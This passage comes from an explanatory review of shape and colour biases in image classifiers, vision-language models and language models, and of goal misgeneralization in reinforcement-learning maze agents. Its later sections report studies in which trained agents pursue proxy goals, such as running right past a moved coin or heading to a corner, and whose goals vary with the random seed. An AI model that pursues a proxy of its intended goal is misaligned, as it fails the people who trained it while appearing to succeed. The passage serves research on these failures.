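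Size is one source of salience in pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained a small ResNet on images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape helped predict the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was the better predictor. They found a similar pattern with photographs of birds. As backgrounds became better predictors of the type of bird, networks made more mistakes than an ideal classifier would on birds shown against a background typical of another type. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced these mistakes.

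This also helps explain why Tartaglini and colleagues found more shape choices when they faded the background. A texture that fills the whole picture covers many more pixels than one confined to a cat.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports an experiment in which larger patches added to pictures of handwritten digits scored higher on a mathematical measure of salience. In more realistic data, networks' predictions were closer to labels based on an easy but wrong feature than to the true labels, and the wrong labels also scored higher on salience. However, the researchers identified these wrong labels by inspecting the networks' predictions, so the close match is partly a result of how the labels were chosen.

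### A visual diet modelled on human development

Newborns see blurred, faint and almost colourless images, while networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference affects what networks prefer. They used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to alter training pictures, so that the pictures gained sharpness, contrast and colour as training went on.

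As simulated age increased, the pictures became less blurred, to imitate improving visual acuity, and their colour went gradually from grey to full strength. Contrast sensitivity, the ability to detect faint differences between light and dark, also increased. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the researchers broke each picture down into wave patterns of different widths and removed the weakest ones. They lowered the cut-off with simulated age, so fainter patterns gradually appeared.

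An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 on the repainted pictures, meaning it chose shape in 34 per cent of the answers that matched shape or texture. The strongest version of the diet raised this to 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old. A milder version reached 0.70 and also classified ordinary photographs slightly better than the standard network (65 per cent compared with 63 per cent). A shape bias therefore need not reduce accuracy, although the stronger versions of the diet did reduce it.

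Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three changes to find out which part of the diet mattered. In this comparison, maturing contrast sensitivity alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the full diet and 0.34 for ordinary training, or about three quarters of the gain. Blur alone reached only 0.41, although earlier research had concentrated on it. The researchers suggest that strong contrasts carry an object's overall structure, while faint ones mostly carry texture. They trained only one network for each combination, so small differences may be due to chance.

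The order of the stages also mattered. Networks trained on the same degraded pictures in shuffled order ended up with a weaker shape bias than those trained on them in order of age. This suggests that the features a network learns to use early continue to influence it after other features become visible.

Smith and colleagues gave toddlers a shape bias by teaching them names for categories defined by shape, whereas Lu and colleagues' diet kept the labels the same and made texture harder to see. Both methods can produce learners that favour shape, so the diet's result does not show that children's bias comes from poor eyesight. Lu and colleagues also chose how many months of childhood each round of training represented, which makes it hard to conclude much from the bias appearing at a simulated age of about 20 months.

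In a further test, networks had to find abstract shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. A network trained on the strongest diet named the hidden shape in 36 per cent of pictures, compared with 9 per cent for a network trained in the ordinary way. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs named it in only 14 per cent, even though such networks score highly on the cue-conflict test. It had learned to ignore texture in one kind of picture without becoming much better at seeing how the parts of a scene form a shape.

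### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can do the novel noun task almost as a child does, with the objects and the question in the prompt. Their parameters do not change during the test, so their answers depend on preferences acquired in training.

Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a Claude model in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*. They photographed solids resembling wooden blocks, such as cubes and cones, in four colours. In one task, the model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", then had to name a yellow cube. In another, it saw three objects of the same shape and colour with one name and had to say whether the name also applied to an object that matched only in shape or only in colour. A third task used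 no names and asked which object in a group was the odd one out.

The models had a moderate preference for shape overall. In both naming tasks, the preference was stronger with photographs than with descriptions of the same objects. In the odd-one-out task, only Gemini showed this pattern. Claude favoured shape more strongly with descriptions, and GPT-4o leaned the same way, though not reliably.

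When objects were described in words, models favoured shape more if the shape came first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than if the colour did. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat the first feature as more important because people tend to mention what matters. A photograph gives no such hint because it shows every feature at once. If this explanation is right, the models resemble children in using clues about what a speaker means. But they may simply give more weight to earlier words, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

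A larger study, *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), examined how much an object can change before it loses its name. The researchers used image generators to create 90 objects. A third were familiar, such as chairs, a third were hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and a third were entirely new. The researchers then altered each object in 11 ways, in up to 20 steps, to produce 19,176 images. Some alterations deformed the object or added or removed parts, while others changed its texture, colour or background.

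Qwen-2 VL, Idefics-3, Molmo-2, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini-2.5 Flash were each shown an original object with an invented name and an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people rated 800 of the same pairs, giving 2,400 judgments in all.

People and models ranked the alterations similarly. Adding or removing parts lowered the ratings most, followed by deforming the shape, while changing the colour or background made little difference to most models. But the models extended names much more widely than people did. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, which means they no longer accepted the name, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

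Some of this came from a general tendency to agree. When shown pairs of completely different objects, which any person would reject, Qwen-2 VL gave a rating of 6 in 30 per cent of cases. A model can therefore rank features much as people do and still judge poorly whether a particular object belongs to a category.

The ranking is weaker evidence of a shape bias than a cue-conflict test would be. Ten steps of removing parts may change a picture more than ten steps of changing its texture, and the study had no common scale for the two. The comparison between people and models avoids this problem because both rated the same pictures. The researchers also found 18 unsatisfactory alterations when they checked 100 of the more complex ones by hand.

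The models in these two studies all predate the leading models of late 2026, so their exact scores may be out of date. The effects of word order and a general tendency to agree are still worth checking for in any newer model, since either could be mistaken for a preference for a feature.

### Whether models of text learn a rule about names

Most of these tests measure a preference without showing whether the learner has formed a second-order generalization. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* tests for this directly in small language models, which learn by predicting the next word. The training text described 32 categories in sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." Within each category, the invented word for shape ("mundi" for blickets) stayed the same, while the words for colour and texture varied.

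Across 120 training runs, the models always preferred the right shape word for a noun they knew. For new nouns, they chose the right word 50 to 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The main test gave no example of the new category, so even a learner who knew the rule would have had to guess.

A fairer follow-up experiment gave the models one sentence describing a zull and then tested them on zulls again. The right shape word's average rank in their predictions rose from 5.65 to 4.28. But it rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the test used a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat a word from the sentence, whichever noun came next.

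This is better evidence that the models lacked the rule, but it also has a weakness. The new nouns had never appeared in training, so the models had no basis for telling them apart, and the models' internal activity was nearly identical for all of them. Such a model could not link a shape to "zull" in particular even if it had learned that shape is what matters.

In another experiment, models learned a simpler strategy. Some categories in the training text had a constant texture instead of a constant shape, and these categories appeared in sentences with a different pattern. Models predicted the right texture word at least 98 per cent of the time when the sentence pattern was present, but 14 to 24 per cent of the time when they had only the noun. They had learned which kind of word fits which sentence, and this was enough to predict most of the text without learning how categories work.

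Training that requires a model to use new names might produce a different result. One network in Ritter's study was given a few labelled pictures and had to label another. The researchers reassigned the labels after each step, so memorizing them was useless. The network applied new labels by shape, but this preference came from the Inception network that supplied its input, and its bias was almost exactly as strong as Inception's. Learning to use a new name from one example was therefore separate from learning which feature the name should follow. A fair test for language models would combine the two by training them on many small vocabularies with changing nouns and then giving them one example of a new category.

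## Which feature reinforcement-learning agents treat as the goal

Researchers can test a reinforcement-learning agent's preferences much as they test a toddler's, by putting two objects in front of it and recording which one it reaches. Three experiments published between 2017 and 2023 used this method to test whether agents favoured shape or colour.

### The children's test in a simulated room

In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the 1988 dax experiment for an agent in a simulated three-dimensional room. In each episode, the agent started at one end of the room, with two objects at the other end, and received a single word such as "pencil" or "blue". It saw the room as an image of 84 by 84 pixels and typically needed about 60 small movements to reach an object. It received a reward of +10 for bumping into the matching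 object and -10 for bumping into the other one.

The researchers made the word "dax" ambiguous by always pairing it with a black pencil and never showing the agent black things or pencils in any other context. Every reward for "dax" was therefore consistent with both "go to pencils" and "go to black things". In the test, the agent received the word "dax" and had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork. It had never seen forks or anything blue in training, so it had learned no other name for either object that could have ruled that object out.

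The agent did not learn during these tests. Each choice by shape scored +10 and each choice by colour −10, and the researchers averaged the scores over 1,000 test episodes. If p is the share of choices that went by shape, the average is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A score of 0 therefore means no preference, and a score of +5 means the agent chose by shape 75 per cent of the time.

Hill and colleagues trained agents on three different vocabularies alongside "dax".

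| Shape words | Colour words | Preference when told "dax" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Colour |
| 8 | 8 | Colour |
| 20 | 0 | Shape |

An agent that learns only colour words has little reason to attend to shape, so its colour bias is expected. The result for the balanced vocabulary is more informative, because the agent still favoured colour when it had as many shape words to learn. Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent receives colour directly in its pixel values but has to work out shape, so specializing in colour raises its reward sooner. They also modified some agents to show which layers of the visual network each word drew on. Colour words relied on the early layers and shape words relied more on the later ones, as expected under this explanation.

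Training on the third vocabulary reversed the preference without any change to the network. Hill and colleagues concluded that the shape bias of networks trained on ImageNet probably comes from ImageNet's categories, which are mostly based on shape, rather than from the networks' architecture. They suggested that children's shape bias may have a similar source, since American children hear more words for shape-based categories than for colours.

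The agents with a shape bias had more shape words than those with the balanced vocabulary, but they also had no colour words, so either difference could have contributed to the bias. An agent with 20 shape words and eight colour words would have been closer to a child's situation. The paper's learning curves show only the best five of 16 copies of each agent, which ran with different training settings. The curves are a good guide to what successful agents learned, but not to how often an agent ends up with the opposite preference.

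A child in the novel noun task hears "dax" for the first time in the laboratory, whereas the agent had earned rewards for finding daxes throughout its training. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could not learn a name from a single example. Their experiment therefore shows how an agent resolves an ambiguous goal when its other goals depend on colour or shape, but it does not show that the agent had a second-order generalization it could apply to a new word.

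### A yellow gem or a red line

The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained had no words and only one kind of goal, so nothing else in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. In two of their other experiments, the goal was always in roughly the same place during training, and agents often learned to go to that place instead of to the object. In this maze experiment, the yellow line appeared at a random spot in each new maze, so the agent could identify it only by its appearance.

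When the trained agent met a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials. This figure excludes mazes in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise moved as competently as before. Langosco and colleagues reported that the behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of a training run. They described the agent as generalizing by colour rather than shape.

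This fits what Hill and colleagues found with a balanced vocabulary, and what Scimeca and colleagues found with image classifiers, which favoured colour when every feature predicted the label equally well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from the same explanation, that an agent observes colour directly but has to learn shape, and trained more than 1,000 agents to test it.

### What the agent could see

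Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found problems with the original maze. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a large maze, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide, and a thin diagonal line can vanish. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line was invisible to the agent about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

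By a rough calculation, an agent with no preference could still reach the gem first about 65 per cent of the time. Suppose it goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses at random if it can see both or neither. If the two objects disappear independently, it sees only the gem in 40 per cent of mazes and only the line in 10 per cent. It would then reach the gem first in all of the first group and half of the remaining 50 per cent.

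That is well short of 89 per cent, so poor visibility probably does not explain the whole result. But it could account for much of the gap between 50 and 89 per cent, which is why Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original evidence relatively weak. They also point out that an agent that often cannot see its goal may learn a general search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, as well as what the goal looks like.

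### A smaller maze and a hundred copies

They therefore built a simpler maze with a fixed size of five squares by five, in which both objects were visible. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, so that a yellow gem was exactly the same yellow as a yellow line. They also removed dead ends, which can let one object block the only path to the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train hundreds.

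The first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as the original agent had. They then ran the same training 100 times, changing only the random seed, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, and preference by how often it reached each object first. Because agents sometimes step on the other object by accident, an agent that fully prefers the gem scores about 80 per cent, and one that fully prefers the line scores about 20 per cent. A score near 50 per cent means the agent prefers neither object.

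In the test with a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem. Several were just as competent but had no preference. The results so far matched the original description of the agents as following colour.

The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same agents again. Many of them now preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. Agents looking for yellow things should not have changed their preference, since a green line is no more yellow than a red one. With a blue line, some agents became much less competent.

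### Three channels instead of colours

The explanation is the way a computer stores a picture. It records each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue light, and the agent receives them as three separate grids called channels. Yellow has no channel of its own because it is a mixture of red and green.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
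| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

An agent can find a yellow line using only one of the three colour channels. It could learn to look for a bright mark in either the green or the red channel, and both would work in every training maze. The training favours neither, so the task is underspecified in a way that the designers had not considered.

When the green-channel agent chooses between a yellow gem and a red line, it goes to the gem, because the gem is bright in the green channel and the red line is not. If the line is green instead, both objects are bright in that channel, and the agent goes to the line, which looks exactly like the yellow line from training. Someone would conclude that this agent prefers colour if they ran only the red-line test, or shape if they ran only the green-line test.

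An agent that relies on the red channel should do the opposite, choosing a red line over the gem and the gem over a green line. Some agents chose the gem over the green line, as predicted, but most agents did not choose the red line over the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the cause was the textured backgrounds of the mazes, whose colours were unevenly spread across the three channels and could have made the goal easier to see in some channels than in others.

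To test this, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, where a yellow line shows up only in the red and green channels. The results with red and green lines were now much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, about as many preferred red as green. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. The difference between red and green also disappeared with grey backgrounds, although more agents became less competent.

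### How much the channel explains

On a black background, removing the red channel from a yellow line leaves a green line, and removing the green channel leaves a red one. An agent's choice between the green and red lines therefore shows which channel it relies on. If the channel explanation is right, the agents that prefer the green line to the red line should be the same ones that prefer the yellow gem to the red line.

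Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with a regression, which fits a straight line to predict one measurement from another. The preference for green over red lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in agents' preference for the gem over the red line (R² = 0.56). This strongly supports the idea that much of the apparent preference for colour came from the choice of channel.

The straight-line fit also leaves a good deal unexplained, and the researchers had expected a closer fit. Measurement error is too small to explain the gap, because each preference comes from 1,000 mazes and chance would shift it by only a percentage point or two. Either the relationship isn't linear, or something other than the choice of channel also affects what agents do.

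One agent, named Agent-8894 after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel would have ranked the red line last. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that Agent-8894 may have learned to recognize the line's shape and also to favour green, but less strongly.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the goal appeared only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralization when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem. A yellow line looks exactly like the red line in the red channel, so the agents should have chosen it. Instead, about half of them pursued the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

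When the same agents had to choose between a red line and a blue or green one, some chose the red line in more than 80 per cent of mazes. Agents that simply headed straight for the red line would have reached it less often, so these agents must have been steering around the other object. The researchers suggest that they may have treated blue and green lines as walls. If so, a yellow line, which contains green, might also have repelled some agents, so that they went to the gem instead. This would mean that agents can respond to a colour channel that carried no information about the goal during training.

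### Different seeds, different goals

Within each group of 100 agents, training runs differed only in the random seed. The seed determined both the network's initial parameters and the mazes in which the agent trained, so the experiments do not show which mattered more. The copies of an image classifier in Ritter's study also varied with the seed, but all of them favoured shape by the end of training. Among the maze agents, some fully competent copies preferred the green line to the yellow gem and others preferred the gem. No measure of success in training would have distinguished them, because they all reached the yellow line reliably.

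This also helps explain why Langosco and colleagues found consistent behaviour across seeds. Even in the simplified maze, agents trained with textured backgrounds mostly made the same choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Their differences became clear only when the line was green. Agents trained from different seeds may therefore make the same choice on one cue-conflict test but differ on the next.

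To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in the red, green and blue channels, so an agent has more ways to find the goal. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual cases.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Strong preferences for the matching colour were rare with these objects, although the original maze had suggested they were the norm. Two other agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel, the only one in which the two lines differ. Another agent did worse than one moving at random when both lines were a single pure colour.

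Agent-439's preference is unlikely to be a fluke of testing, since it comes from 1,000 mazes, although a search through so many measurements was bound to turn up some unusual cases. How common such agents are is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even at a rate of 1 in 512, an engineer who trained ten copies would have only a 2 per cent chance of getting an agent like this.

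Brown and Young found that their newer maze agents generally followed shape more than colour. They trained each agent with a single seed, but covered many different training histories.

Seeds matter outside reinforcement learning too. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. All the models got at least 99 per cent of new strings of these two kinds right.

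The researchers then tested the models on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". Some models accepted these strings, as they would if they were counting brackets, and others rejected them. Models with two or three layers could do either, depending on the training settings and the random seed.

A few single-layer models did neither and instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. This rule would have wrongly accepted half of the strings they had to reject in training, and they scored too well there to have been using it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from an early stage of learning and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of string. So the rule that a learner follows on new data may not be among those that fit the training data.

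### What "prefers colour" left out

For many of the maze agents, the goal feature was brightness in one particular colour channel. The experimenters used a broader description, "prefers colour", which is natural for people because they see yellow as a single colour and cannot inspect its red and green parts separately. Both descriptions predict that the agent will choose the yellow gem over the red line, so only a test with a different object could show that the broader one was wrong.

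Psychologists have run into the same problem with animals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes rats that learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint on the walls. They had seemed to be telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Once the researchers controlled for smell, the apparent ability disappeared.

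A description of an agent's goal is a hypothesis, which can be tested in a situation where a rival description predicts different behavior. Langosco and colleagues did this with an agent trained in a video game to collect a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It could have been trying to move right or trying to reach the wall, so they built a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

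The same experiment showed that one network can contain more than one candidate for "the goal". Besides its policy, the agent had a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come and guided the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, but the policy moved the agent straight through the wall.

Another of their agents was trained in mazes where a piece of cheese was always somewhere in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent often went to the corner anyway. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided, predicted the agent's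 choice with 82 per cent accuracy. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even after controlling for the number of steps needed to reach it.

Mini and colleagues also found that 11 grids of activity inside the network tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these grids with activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent if the cheese was in the same place. The agent was therefore using the position of the cheese, and going to the top right corner was only part of what it had learned. Their evidence supports the view that the agent has two goals, whose influence depends on the layout of the maze.

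Recent robot models show how easily we can credit a system with a more general goal than it has. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm. In familiar scenes, the models appear to reach for whatever object the instruction names. When the researchers switched the positions of the named object and another object, five of the six models almost always closed the gripper where the named object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes.

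When a model went to the old location, either the scene or the instruction could have prompted it. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object in it. Three of the models still went to the location from the scene's original task, as if the instruction had not changed. The other three, including π0.5 in most episodes, went to where the newly named object had been in training.

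In π0.5, the instruction can help the model find the named object in the image, or it can influence the arm's movement directly. Zhang and colleagues then blocked each route separately. Blocking the direct route raised the number of times the arm reached a moved object from 29 to 64 out of 200, by a stricter count than before. Blocking the route through the image reduced the number to zero. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so success in those scenes could not have shown that this route was pulling the arm toward a remembered place.

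## How earlier training shapes the goals an agent learns later

The maze agents described so far each learned to reach a single kind of goal. Many AI systems instead train in several stages with different objectives, and what they learn in one stage may affect how they generalize after the next. Brown and Young studied this by training maze agents on one goal and then on another. They also built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history.

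The training goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), 12 objects in all. The researchers trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy on a different second goal, a red or black object in one of the four shapes. They left out blue second goals because they expected blue and red to give equivalent results, since each occupies one colour channel.

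This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. To develop the model, Brown and Young trained 190 more, for a total of 298, adding mazes that also contained a distractor, an object with no effect on the reward.

Every agent took the same test, choosing between two objects in each of the 276 pairs that 24 objects can form. Some of the objects were green, circular or shaped like a hollow diamond, and no agent had trained to reach anything with any of those features.

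### Consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects

An agent that has only learned to reach a red cross has no obvious reason to rank a blue ring above a green circle, so its choices between them could be erratic. Brown and Young checked this with Elo scores, the system that rates chess players. For each agent, every object receives a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

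P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10:1. The formula also requires an agent's choices to be consistent, so an agent that prefers A to B by 2:1 and B to C by 3:1 must prefer A to C by 6:1.

The researchers calculated scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right for 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The agents therefore behaved as if each object had a fixed worth, even though training on one object at a time never required them to compare two.

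Reaching neither object counted as a third outcome and scored zero. The average object scored below zero, so agents did not pursue most of the objects they met. Agents whose goals had included a wider variety of colours and shapes pursued more objects.

### What the first goal leaves behind

To measure how much an agent valued a feature, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects that had it. After one stage of training, shape usually counted for more than colour. For example, the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. One exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

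Black had the least influence of any training feature. The walls of the maze were also black, so an agent that headed for anything black would often have run into a wall. The colour may also have been hard to pick out. Agents with black goals learned to follow shape instead.

Agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, neither of which had earned it a reward in the second stage. To test whether this happened generally, the researchers compared agents whose training histories differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature much more if it had appeared in their first goal, even when it was absent from the second.

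When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second goal made the agent value that feature more, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that had learned to reach one red object valued red more after training on a red cross, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

Swapping the order of two goals could change an agent's preferences. If the goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape less when it was part of the second goal than when it was part of the first. If the goals shared no feature, order made little difference.

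The learning curves fit this pattern. Performance often dropped when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. For some agents, performance didn't drop because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

### A model with ten hidden numbers

Brown and Young's agents each have a network with 4.8 million parameters. Their model replaces these parameters with ten latent values, hidden numbers that together determine an agent's preferences. A policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust an agent's parameters to increase its reward. Brown and Young's method, called latent policy gradients, adjusts the latent values instead.

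The model describes each object with a list, φ, of ten ones and zeros, covering four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for red, a one for cross and zeros elsewhere. The latent values form a second list, w. A table of numbers called the salience matrix, S, converts them into the value of each feature, and an object's value is the sum over its features:

v = φ · Sw

In a maze with objects a and b, the probability that the agent reaches a first is

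P(a) = e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero. With a single object, the formula becomes the logistic function, e^v / (1 + e^v). An agent then reaches an object with a value of 0 half the time and one with a value of 5 more than 99 per cent of the time.

A stage of training changes w step by step to increase

J = P(goal) + τ · h(P(goal))

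The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second, in which h stands for entropy, gives a bonus for choices that are less predictable. The number τ sets the size of the bonus, which keeps the goal's value from growing for ever. The direction of each step is the gradient of J:

∇J = (1 − τv) · P(1 − P) · Sᵀφ

The first factor shrinks to zero as the goal's value approaches its target, 1/τ, so training stops there. The last factor, Sᵀφ, depends only on the salience matrix and the current goal's features. It stays the same throughout the stage, so w moves in a straight line.

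Many settings of w would give the goal its target value. Together they form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in ten dimensions. Training moves w in a straight line at right angles to this hyperplane, so w ends at the nearest point on it, called a projection. Training in the model therefore makes the smallest change to w that brings the goal to its target value, which is why it leaves so much earlier learning in place.

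If a maze also contains a distractor, the calculation pushes down the value of the distractor's features as well.

### Training on a red cross, then a red plus

A simplified example shows how the observed effects arise. Suppose red has a salience of 1, each shape has a salience of 2, and no feature affects the value of any other. All values start at zero, and the target is 5. In each stage, every feature of the goal changes by

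change in value = (salience² / sum of salience² for the goal's features) × (target − goal's current value)

Salience is squared because it counts twice, once in how far training moves a latent value and once in converting that latent value into a feature's value.

For a red cross, the squared salience is 1 for red and 4 for cross. Red therefore gets one fifth of the target of 5, a value of 1, and cross gets four fifths, a value of 4.

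The agent then trains on a red plus. Red is already worth 1, so the red plus needs only 4 more to reach the target. Red gains one fifth of this, or 0.8, and the plus shape gains the other 3.2.

| Training | Red | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red plus only | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The cross keeps its value of 4 because the second stage never involves it, which is an example of persistence. Red is strengthened, with a value of 1.8 instead of 1. The plus shape ends at 3.2 instead of 4 because red already supplied part of the value required for the new goal.

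Psychologists call the last effect blocking. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida (2010), in *Knowledge as Process*, explain that people and animals learn little or nothing about a new cue if another cue already predicts the same outcome. For example, an animal that has learned to expect a shock after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model (1972), a standard account of such conditioning. In both models, the amount learned depends on the gap between the outcome and what all the cues together predict.

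Blocking is only partial in the example because red carried little of the first goal's value. If the second goal had been a blue cross, with a salience of 1 for blue, the cross shape would already have supplied 4 of the 5 points needed, and blue would have ended at 0.2 instead of 1.

The example also predicts that the agent would favour its old goal over its new one after both stages of training. The red plus is then worth 5, but the red cross is worth 5.8, because red gained value after the agent had finished training on the cross. In a maze containing both objects, the agent would go to the cross about 69 per cent of the time.

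### How well the model predicts preferences

For the real model, Brown and Young did not pick saliences by hand but adjusted 57 numbers, shared by all 298 agents, until the predictions matched the agents' choices as closely as possible. The 57 numbers were the 55 entries of S, the value of τ and a common starting point for the latent values.

The fitted target value was about 1.4, well below the 5 in the example. At that value, the model predicts that an agent has an 81 per cent chance of reaching its goal. The fit also produced a strength for each feature, which corresponds to the squared salience. The strengths were 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 each for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black.

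These strengths explain the exception among the single-goal agents. The model's formula assigns about two thirds of a red cross's value to the cross shape, but more than half of a red diamond's value to the color red.

With the full salience matrix, training on one feature can also change the value of another. For example, training on a diamond raised the value of circles but had almost no effect on hollow diamonds, which have the same outline. Training on a cross lowered the value of the plus, even though a plus is a cross turned 45 degrees. People would probably group these shapes differently.

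To find out which parts of the model mattered, the researchers compared it with simpler versions. The table shows the average prediction error, measured as KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. For the last column, they fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

| Version of the model | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents predicted from one-stage agents |
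|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Counts only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No model that adds up the values of separate features could have had an error below 0.125 on all the agents. Given that limit, the full model achieved about 89 per cent of the possible improvement over treating every outcome as equally likely. It predicted the preferred object in 88 per cent of pairs with a clear preference, or 79 per cent when the researchers left out the chance of reaching neither object.

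Predictions were much worse when the model left out the first stage, which is strong evidence that agents' preferences depend on more than their latest goal. The evidence that order matters is weaker. A model that was given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model on the whole data set, although the gap was larger when predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents.

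The worked example suggests why. If the agent learned about the red cross and the red plus at the same time, red would be worth about 1.7 and each shape about 3.3. Learning them in sequence gives fairly similar values of 1.8 for red, 4 for the cross and 3.2 for the plus. Order should also hardly matter for many of the agents' training histories. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common, eight trained on the same object twice, and only 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature.

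Each agent was trained with only one random seed. This is a serious limitation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone could change a maze agent's preferences. The agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds might have behaved differently with another seed. Averages over many training histories are more reliable, but some of them cover few agents, since only three single-goal agents were trained on each shape and four on each colour.

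All the agents also had the same type of network, learned with the same algorithm and worked in the same kind of maze. None had more than two stages of training. Brown and Young add that much longer training might reduce the influence of salience and earlier goals. The numbers they found are therefore specific to these agents, and we don't know whether the same equations would fit larger systems with longer training histories.

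### Stored values or a rule about goals

The toddlers who learned four shape-based names in 2002 also carried over a rule about names in general from their training, as did the infants whom Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues trained on function.

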